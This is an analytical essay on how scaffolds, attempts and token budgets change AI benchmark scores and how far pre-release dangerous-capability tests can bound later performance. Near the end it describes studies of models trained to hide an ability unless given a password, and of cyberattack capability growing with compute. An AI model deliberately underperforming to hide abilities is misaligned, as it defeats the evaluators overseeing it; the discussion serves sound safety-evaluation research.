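OpenAI had already objected to the official scaffold in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2% on the benchmark, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The result puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games.

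OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how two changes to the scaffold raised Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. After each action, the official scaffold discarded the private reasoning behind it. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages.

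The two settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 7.8% on the leaderboard isn't comparable with the 38.3% because it comes from a separate "semi-private" set of games. OpenAI's result also doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games and the official scaffold.

ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested through an older type of API that lacked useful features. ARC Prize argues more broadly that a minimal interface supplies everything needed to solve each game and leaves the choice of what to remember to the model. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions.

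OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. So the "neutral" scaffold takes away something Sol had learned to rely on, and a model that had learned to keep good written notes would lose less. The same interface can suit some models much better than others.

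OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its description of the mechanism is plausible, and ARC Prize's own later results with Astra also support it. However, OpenAI's position leaves unclear how much scaffolding to allow. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that gave Opus 5 a shell, searchable logs of the game and the ability to write programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and completed every level. Programmers wrote that scaffold by hand too. ARC Prize tried Astra in a similar setup and treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter.

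ARC Prize now accepts that the two scaffolds measure different things. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, it reports Standard and Provider Adapter results separately and labels each one. But coverage can easily omit the labels. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

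The most recent scores make the problem sharper:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures in the right-hand column come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The Standard figures for the same two models come from two 2026 posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.2's 97.7% must come from the Provider Adapter, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses only these two scaffolds. Anthropic's model leads by almost nine points in one column, and OpenAI's leads by about two in the other.

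### Two models and two scaffolds

The right-hand column isn't quite a single scaffold, because Anthropic's context features differ from OpenAI's. An invented example with two models and the same two scaffolds for both avoids this complication:

| | Scaffold a | Scaffold b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 65 |

Model 2 beats model 1 by 20 points in scaffold a but loses by 5 in scaffold b. This could easily happen with coding agents. Suppose only scaffold b runs tests on every answer. Model 1 writes slightly better code but never tests it, so it gains a lot from b. Model 2 already tests its own work, so it gains little.

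Suppose a company replaces model 1 in scaffold a with model 2 in scaffold b. The score rises from 40 to 65, and somebody asks how much of the 25-point rise is due to the new model.

- If the company swaps the model first, the score goes from 40 to 60 and then to 65. The model gets credit for 20 points and the scaffold for 5.
- If it swaps the scaffold first, the score goes from 40 to 70 and then to 65. The scaffold gets credit for 30 points and the model for −5.

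Both calculations are correct, but the new model raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. They differ because of the interaction, the part of a result that comes from a particular pairing of model and scaffold. Swapped in alone, the new model adds 20 points and the new scaffold adds 30. If the two effects added up, the new pair would score 90. It scores 65, and the 25-point shortfall counts against whichever part is swapped second.

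One way to settle the matter is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It averages each part's contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_{\text{model}}=\tfrac12\big[(60-40)+(65-70)\big]=7.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{scaffold}}=\tfrac12\big[(70-40)+(65-60)\big]=17.5$$

The two credits add up to 25, and neither depends on an arbitrary choice of order. In effect, the rule splits the shortfall equally, subtracting 12.5 points from both the model's 20 and the scaffold's 30.

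However, no actual swap produces a gain of 7.5. A customer who already uses scaffold b and upgrades to model 2 because of that figure will lose 5 points. The credits also depend on the starting pair, and calculating them requires all four scores, including two for pairs the company may never have wanted to run. In the hospital example, if Company A updated its model in the same month that Company B retrained the controller, B would have to test the old controller with the new model and the new controller with the old model. A might already have withdrawn the old model. If the model, controller, search policy, filter and drug database had all changed since the last test, B would have to run 32 combinations of old and new versions.

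### Dividing the spread across many pairs

Shapley averaging explains one change from one pair to another. Variance decomposition is a way to describe a whole table of pairs. It splits each score into an overall average, an effect for the model, an effect for the scaffold, an effect for the pairing and, if there are repeated runs, a remainder for luck:

$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}$$

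Here m is the model, h the scaffold and r the run. In the invented table, the overall average is 58.75. The two models average 55 and 62.5, and the two scaffolds average 50 and 67.5. The differences, 7.5 and 17.5, equal the Shapley credits. Each model's average is 3.75 from the overall average, and each scaffold's is 8.75. After adding these effects to the overall average, each score still differs by 6.25, which is the pairing effect. Dividing the square of each effect by the sum of the three squares attributes 11% of the variation in scores to the model, 59% to the scaffold and 30% to the pairing.

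A share of the variance isn't a share of the score, because variance is calculated from squared differences. The scaffold effect here is a little over twice the model effect, but its share of the variance is more than five times the model's.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in each of five real scaffolds with rather different designs, including Codex and Claude Code. The 107 tasks covered clinical calculation, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and administrative work in a browser. Each model attempted every task three times in each scaffold, for a total of 8,025 runs. Each model ran on the same servers, with the same context window and time limit, in every scaffold.

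Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used results that other teams had already submitted to public leaderboards. The main dataset contains 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Bulut's method comes from educational testing, where item response theory separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of the questions. If p is the probability that a system solves a given task, then

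$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\underbrace{\mu_m+\gamma_h+\delta_{mh}}_{\text{ability of the system}}-\;\text{difficulty of the task}$$

Ability is split into three terms, one each for the model, the scaffold and the pairing of the two. Bulut repeated the analysis on 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line benchmark used in one of the Meta-Harness searches.

*DeltaScience* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold on 65 private tasks from scientific research, with five runs of each. These are the results of all three studies, in percent of the variance:

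| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedicalHarness*, average of four task types | 58 | 12 | 12 | 18 (repeated runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53 | 38 | 9 | |
| SWE-bench Verified, well-connected subset | 81 | 14 | 5 | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88 | 8 | 4 | |
| *DeltaScience* | 15.9 (model and scaffold together) | | | 52.3 (task difficulty), 31.8 (interaction with the task, and residual) |

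The model has the largest share in every row that separates its contribution from the scaffold's. But the scaffold's share ranges from 8% to 38%, and two of the rows that differ most come from the same benchmark.

### Why the shares differ

Much of the disagreement within SWE-bench Verified comes from missing combinations of model and scaffold. Of the 111 models in Bulut's data, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds were run with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, a good score could be due to either. The statistical method still splits the credit between them, but the split comes mostly from its starting assumptions about how effects are distributed.

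Bulut therefore removed runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. This left 35 runs across 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14%. I think the lower figure is the better one, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share and 54% to 93% for the model's. The shares are also calculated from squared differences, which makes the scaffold's effect look smaller than it is. After taking square roots, the typical difference between scaffolds was about two-fifths as large as the typical difference between models.

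The choice of models also matters, because the more the models differ from each other, the larger their share will be. Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%. Models improved so much over that period that it would be surprising if the scaffold had the largest share. In the medical study, the scaffold had a smaller effect than the model on all four types of task when Wang and colleagues included all five models. When they restricted the analysis to three of the models, the scaffold had the larger effect on the patient-history tasks.

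This also explains a comparison in *DeltaScience*. Moving the model HY4 from a scaffold called CodeBuddy to one called DSH raised its score by 11.0 points, from 27.3 to 38.3. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5.1 points in CodeBuddy and 6.0 in DSH. These results don't show that scaffolds generally matter twice as much as models, because the 5.1 points separate HY4 from its smaller version, HY4 Flash, and a weaker model would have produced a bigger gap. *DeltaScience* tested only HY4 in more than one scaffold, so its results can't be used to divide the 15.9% any further.

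How much the scaffold matters depends on the task. For the patient histories, which were too long to fit into the model's context window, the scaffold accounted for 25% of the variance in scores, or 40% including its interaction with the model. GPT-OSS-120B answered 36% of those questions correctly in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 80% in Claude Code. On the clinical data tasks, hardly any system succeeded, and luck accounted for 40% of the variance, slightly more than the model did.

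Wang and colleagues also found that, on the calculation and patient-history tasks, the scaffolds usually differed mainly in whether a run ended with any answer at all. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered in every scaffold, scores mostly varied by only 2 to 6 points. So a large part of what looks like medical ability in these scores is finishing in time and putting the answer in the right place. Failures of this kind still matter to a hospital, but fixing them is quite different from finding a model that knows more medicine.

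#### What "pair" includes

The pairing term can reflect a real interaction between model and scaffold. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold that let them switch off one mechanism at a time. Without a tool for keeping a plan, GPT-OSS-120B ended its attempts at the browser tasks much earlier, and its score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. Qwen3.6-35B showed no clear change on the same tasks.

The interaction term can also include variation from other sources. Leaderboard entries often list the same model and scaffold but differ in the scaffold's version or the number of attempts allowed. Bulut found that repeated submissions under the same labels differed by more than measurement error could explain. Corrupted data can also inflate the term. Two SWE-bench files wrongly marked all or most tasks as failures, and leaving them in would have made the variance for model-scaffold pairs more than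 five times as large. *DeltaScience* uses "interaction" in a different sense. Its 31.8% covers systems that do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, along with whatever the other terms leave unexplained, while Bulut's method separates out task difficulty before dividing up ability.

Earlier research disagreed about whether pairings matter. As Bulut recounts, one group had found that model ability and scaffold ability simply add up, while another had found that the ranking of scaffolds reverses from one model to the next. Bulut's answer is somewhere in between. A purely additive formula fits the data significantly worse on both benchmarks, but the departures are fairly small. For a pair that nobody had run before, predictions from the model and scaffold alone were off by 7.4 points on average on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. (Simply taking the average of the same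 model's other runs did nearly as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points.)

Individual errors can be much larger than the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

None of these shares measures the effect of changing a particular part. In the leaderboard data, teams chose their models and scaffolds together, so Bulut warns against reading the effects as causal. The medical study avoids this problem by running every combination, but its results apply to five mid-sized open models and five general-purpose scaffolds that any of those models could use. If a scaffold is trained around one model, the pairing may well account for a larger share, because the search keeps whatever raises that pair's score. The mathematics scaffold from the Meta-Harness experiments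 did transfer to other models, but it helped some of them far more than others. Shares for safety scores can differ from all of these.

### Ranking systems and ranking models

A leaderboard can rank systems reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of both rankings, using nearly 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how stable a ranking would be if evaluators repeated the exercise with similar tasks and, for a ranking of models, similar scaffolds.

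In the same data, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. If a model does well because it happens to suit a scaffold, that is useful to a customer who will buy the two together, but it is noise to someone who wants to know which model is best in general.

The formula for models makes clear what more testing can achieve:

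$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{\sigma^2_{M}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{M\times T}}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{M\times H}}{n_H}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_T\,n_H}}$$

The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The denominator contains the variance from models suiting particular tasks, the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and a remainder. The number of tasks is n_T, and the number of scaffolds is n_H. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain n_T, but not the scaffold term.

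Suppose lasting differences between models and the effects of scaffold fit both have a variance of 1, and the evaluators use two scaffolds. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. With ten scaffolds, the maximum is 0.91. The benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied had only two or three scaffolds each. On Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task test of web browsing, using infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.148 to 0.153.

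They also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models would be under two different scaffolds. The figure was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which is about reproducing scientific results, but only 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577), so the low agreement could be partly due to which scaffolds people happened to try.

Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or scaffolds varied more in overall ability. This differs greatly from Bulut's figures of 81% and 88% for the model. The benchmarks differ, and so does the definition of a model. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, while Sun and colleagues would classify such a setting as part of the system. Astra's results in the Standard scaffold range from 17.5% to 62.7%. That whole range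 would count as a difference between models under Hardy and colleagues' definition, but not under Sun and colleagues'.

Total scores can also hide differences between scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models do in which tasks they help with. Two scaffolds could therefore have the same score but fail on different cases, and a hospital that compared only total scores would miss the difference.

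A scaffold may change the size of one model's lead over another even when the ranking stays the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tripled in the scaffold that shows the model worked examples. But each pairing of model and scaffold had only one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and the largest effect of a scaffold on a single model was a difference of four tasks.

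### Vendors' coding tools against simpler loops

If scaffolds can matter this much, evaluators who use a plain one may underestimate models that normally run in a carefully engineered product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has heard this objection to its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which an AI agent running the model succeeds half the time.

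METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) directly compares two of METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

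Neither vendor's tool did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens, and quadrupling it in a preliminary test barely changed its result in Claude Code.

Part of this may be because the products mostly serve people who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run without any human input. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also used the general version of GPT-5, and it acknowledges that GPT-5-Codex, a version made for coding, might be much better at using the Codex scaffold.

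METR's result and the 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 are compatible. Claude Code and ReAct both let the model build on its earlier work, whereas OpenAI traced Sol's trouble on ARC-AGI-3 to losing its earlier reasoning. Similarly, in the medical study, Qwen3.6-35B's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05 when Wang and colleagues switched off the summaries that keep a long history within a limited context. I suspect the scaffold matters most when it lacks something the model needs, and less once the basics are there. But HY4 gained 11 points from moving between two complete coding tools, so I wouldn't rely on this explanation too heavily.

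METR's preliminary measurements also show a possible interaction between model and scaffold. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR takes such differences into account when it tests a new model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes any spurious failures. It then runs the main test on separate tasks. A published time horizon is therefore a score for the model in a scaffold that METR picked to suit it, and two models on the same chart may have run in different scaffolds.

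## Does a trained scaffold add ability, and can tests of the model anticipate it?

A better scaffold can raise a model's average score in two ways. It can make the model more reliable on a problem it already solves sometimes. For example, a scaffold that checks each answer before submitting it might raise the success rate from one attempt in ten to nine in ten. A scaffold can also let the model solve a problem it never solved before, perhaps by fetching a document it lacked. An evaluator could have anticipated the first kind of gain by running the old system many times.

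The difference matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers run these tests before release to estimate what anyone could later do with the model, including with scaffolds that don't exist yet.

### Solving a task at least once

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two effects by experiment. (Their title uses "elicitation" for more reliable success. Among evaluators, the word usually means the effort to draw out the strongest performance a model can give.) Their measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. An evaluator makes n attempts at each of N tasks and counts the successes, cᵢ for task i. The estimate is then

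$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_N}{N},\qquad q_i=\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

qᵢ is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded for task i all fail. When k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary success rate.

Here is an invented case with two tasks and four attempts at each:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on task A | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
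| Successes on task B | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| pass@1 | 25% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 50% |

For the old scaffold at k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of the four attempts contain only failures, so each task contributes 1 − 3/6 = 50%. The new scaffold doubles the ordinary success rate but halves the number of tasks the system ever solves. It is therefore better for a customer who always takes the first answer, while the old scaffold is better for someone who can try four times and recognise a correct answer.

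Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but the correct one still has to be identified. That is easy if the answer is a program that either works or crashes. In the hospital example, picking the best of 64 discharge letters would require a doctor.

### Mostly the same tasks, more often

Kim and colleagues used the Meta-Harness search, with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer and at most 40 candidates per search. They first applied it to the three classification tests from the original Meta-Harness work: diagnoses (Symptom2Disease), criminal charges (LawBench) and chemical ingredients (USPTO). Their simple scaffold shows the model a fresh sample of labelled examples at each attempt, while the trained scaffold retrieves examples relevant to the case. They also ran a larger model in the simple scaffold for comparison. These are the success rates in percent:

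| Test | Attempts | GPT-OSS-20B, simple scaffold | GPT-OSS-20B, trained scaffold | GPT-OSS-120B, simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, the model scored 25.14 points higher with the trained scaffold than with the simple one when given one attempt per case, but only 3 points higher when given 64. With the simple scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the trained scaffold, it solved 49 of those 53 and 7 others. The 49 shared cases account for 21 of the 25 points, so the trained scaffold mostly helped the model solve cases more consistently when it could already solve them occasionally. An evaluator who ran the simple scaffold 64 times would have seen the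 model solve 49 of the 56 cases it could solve with the trained scaffold.

Even the gain of 3 points at 64 attempts is uncertain, because it disappeared when Kim and colleagues prepared the trained scaffold's memory once and reused it, instead of rebuilding it for each attempt as the scaffold normally does. With GPT-OSS-120B as the model, a trained scaffold raised the LawBench success rate at one attempt from 28.0% to 38.7%, but the rate at 64 attempts fell from 60% to 59%.

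The Symptom2Disease figures for 64 attempts mean little, because random guessing among 22 possible diagnoses would hit the right one at least once about 95% of the time. LawBench is less affected because the model has to write out a set of charges and can't pick from a short list.

A trained scaffold can also lose ability on tasks outside its search. Kim and colleagues applied this scaffold to three new classification tests and supplied labelled examples for each. At 64 attempts, it trailed the simple scaffold by 6 to 11 points. The largest loss was on Banking77, where the model must name the one purpose of a bank customer's message. The scaffold's code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels, and for Banking77 it chose one that allows several answers. That prompt suits LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges, but on Banking77 the model sometimes gave two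 purposes and got no credit.

### Hard tasks, and a document the model never saw

In classification, the scaffold can only rearrange information that the system already has. Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of task in which the system can gather more. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and in AppWorld an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. For HotpotQA, they compared Qwen3-8B with a stronger model four times as large, Qwen3-32B. For AppWorld, the stronger system was the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, at high instead of medium reasoning effort.

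Over all tasks, the trained scaffolds came close to the stronger systems and sometimes beat them. The results on hard tasks, with 128 attempts at each, were less impressive:

| Hard tasks solved at least once | Simple scaffold | Two trained scaffolds | Stronger system, simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

The HotpotQA percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions. If so, the better trained scaffold solved one more of them than the simple scaffold did, and the larger model solved three more. The AppWorld percentages are consistent with 63 hard tasks, in which case the trained scaffolds solved four to six more. The effect on HotpotQA is tiny, but that result alone doesn't rule out scaffolds extending what a model can do.

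Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions in the practice set. The success rate on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3% with one attempt, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but stayed at 73.2% with 128 attempts. In one of the original searches, all 40 candidate scaffolds scored below the larger model on hard questions, whatever the number of attempts.

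One question, about who produced the film *Blow Out*, does show a trained scaffold enabling the model to answer something it couldn't answer with the simple scaffold. The simple scaffold searches twice, and it used the second search to restate the question. In 128 attempts it never reached the abstract about the producer, George Litto, and the system reported that its sources didn't mention a producer. The trained scaffold used the second search to look up a name found in the first. It reached the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

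More attempts with the old scaffold would hardly have helped, since the searches kept missing the document. But evaluators could have anticipated the gain with a quick test of the model, by giving it the abstract and asking the question. This kind of test would likely work wherever the scaffold contributes information that evaluators can supply themselves. Gains are much harder to anticipate when the scaffold finds a better order of work over hundreds of steps.

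With a trained scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B also outscored GPT-OSS-120B on HotpotQA at 128 attempts, 89.0% to 85.3%. So smaller models don't always fall behind when all models get more attempts. But across three repeated searches on each benchmark, the average gain over the simple scaffold always shrank as the number of attempts grew.

Some apparent gains come from changes in answer format. HotpotQA's usual scoring requires the exact reference answer, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the reference is "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, the 32-billion-parameter model scored below the 8-billion-parameter one on a single attempt. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. A search that uses the strict rule can raise the score by finding a scaffold that trims sentences.

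### The case for a ceiling

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, described the problem for safety three years earlier. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, in five groups: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, selection among candidate solutions, and data generation. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. If C is the compute that went into the model, H₀ the old setup and H₁ the improved one, the "compute-equivalent gain" is the number g for which

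$$S(M_C,H_1)=S(M_{gC},H_0)$$

g was above 5 for most of the techniques and above 20 for some. Davidson and colleagues estimated these values from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They also found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could make such improvements. A model that passed its safety tests in January might by June perform like one trained with five times the compute.

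Kim and colleagues' results suggest that g also depends on the number of attempts. On LawBench, the trained scaffold raised the 20-billion-parameter model's score above that of a model six times its size with a single attempt, but the larger model scored higher with 11 or more.

A developer can try to deal with later improvements by testing hard now. Its staff put the model in the best scaffold they can build, with good tools and a generous budget, and remove the model's tendency to refuse. They know the model better than outsiders do and can fine-tune it. If they can't get it to do something dangerous, outsiders probably can't either. The developer then adds a safety margin δ for whatever people may invent before the next test, and treats the model as safe if

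$$S(M,H_{\text{test}})+\delta<T$$

where T is the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. The measured score is only a lower bound on what the model could achieve in the best possible scaffold, because another scaffold may do better. Whether the left side is a ceiling depends entirely on δ.

Some evidence supports a modest δ. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own, simpler scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests a reason, as a hypothesis for future work: developers now train models inside coding loops, so models have already learned the planning and debugging that scaffolds used to supply.

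Fine-tuning strengthens the test further. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the locked ability. In another experiment, researchers suppressed an ability inside the network. Prompting recovered it on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts could therefore miss abilities that the developer's staff, or anyone with a copy of the weights, could bring out.

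### Better scaffolds

The argument assumes that the developer's scaffold is close to the best one. *StarHarness* (2026) suggests how large the error could be if it isn't. The paper used GPT-5.4 to search for better scaffolds for office and IT tasks, then ran those scaffolds unchanged with other models. Scores rose by between 10.7 and 46.3 points. On ITBench, GPT-5.4-mini went from 33.1% to 79.4%, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 50.8% without the new scaffold. A 20-point margin added to GPT-5.4-mini's original score would have covered less than half of its gain. However, the original scaffolds weren't designed to maximize performance, so a serious dangerous-capability test would probably start from a higher score and need a smaller margin.

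A single strong scaffold may also miss tasks that weaker ones solve. *HELIX* (2026) reports that its best scaffold solved 52 of 100 tasks, while all of its scaffolds together solved 79. Part of the difference must come from the extra attempts, since each additional scaffold is another chance to solve a task by luck. The formal argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception* assumes that more elicitation can only add to the distinctions a system can make. That assumption is reasonable when the same scaffold is given a larger budget, but less safe when the scaffold changes, given the four LawBench cases that the trained scaffold lost.

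A well-funded evaluator could run a search like Meta-Harness on a dangerous-capability test before a model's release. This would replace part of the guess about future scaffolds with a measurement. Some guesswork would remain, because one disappointing search reveals rather little about what the next would find. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites work in which automatic search failed to beat simply giving the old system more computation, and in which the scaffolds it found were badly overfitted to their practice tasks.

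### Larger budgets

The easiest way to get more out of a model is to let it work longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how far this goes. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions, and added earlier AISI results on cyberattacks. The scaffold compacted long conversations and let the model submit revised answers. These are the average gains from the budget that evaluators typically use to the largest one tried:

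| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

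The FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. TerminalBench's gain is small partly because its starting budget was already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and convert the gain into points per tenfold increase:

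$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here y is the score and "cap" is the largest budget. If the last doubling of the budget takes a model from 60% to 61%, the result is 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget. They regard anything under 1 point as weak growth. On AISI's short cyberattack tasks, all ten models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens.

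More budget can produce new successes as well as make old ones more reliable. About 8% of those tasks went unsolved in every run until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, required at least 30 million. A test that stopped earlier would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more tokens.

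The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites from AISI's network tests came from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Newer models seem to benefit most. With 2.5 million tokens, the best current models could complete cyberattack tasks that take a human about 2 hours, at an 80% success rate. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take a human about 14 hours at the same success rate. So a developer who sets δ from last year's model will probably set it too low for this year's.

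A flat curve can also mislead. HealthBench scores hardly moved when a model used more tokens on one long attempt. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of cases in which at least one answer reached the median score, their pass mark, rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than 3 points. To benefit, a user would need a way to find the passing answer, which a search policy might provide.

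### New tools and other models

A tool can do a step that the model can't. If A's model fails to recognise a rare drug interaction in all 128 attempts, the hospital's system can still identify it every time by searching C's database. A tool can also fill such a gap in a dangerous task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) uses a definition that allows for this. It places GPT-6 Astra above the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

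Evaluators can sometimes imitate a tool that nobody has built yet. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct, as a perfect checking tool would. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. If an imitation checker makes a dangerous task feasible, the developer knows that a real one would matter, but evaluators still have to guess which tools to imitate.

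Mixtures of models are a bigger problem for the argument, because a developer would have to test its model together with its competitors' models. Suppose a task has two steps. Model A succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while model B has the opposite success rates. Either model alone completes the task in 9% of attempts. A controller that gives each model its better step completes it in 81%, assuming that success on one step doesn't affect success on the other. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and correctly report 9%. Fugu's controller already divides work between different companies' models in this way.

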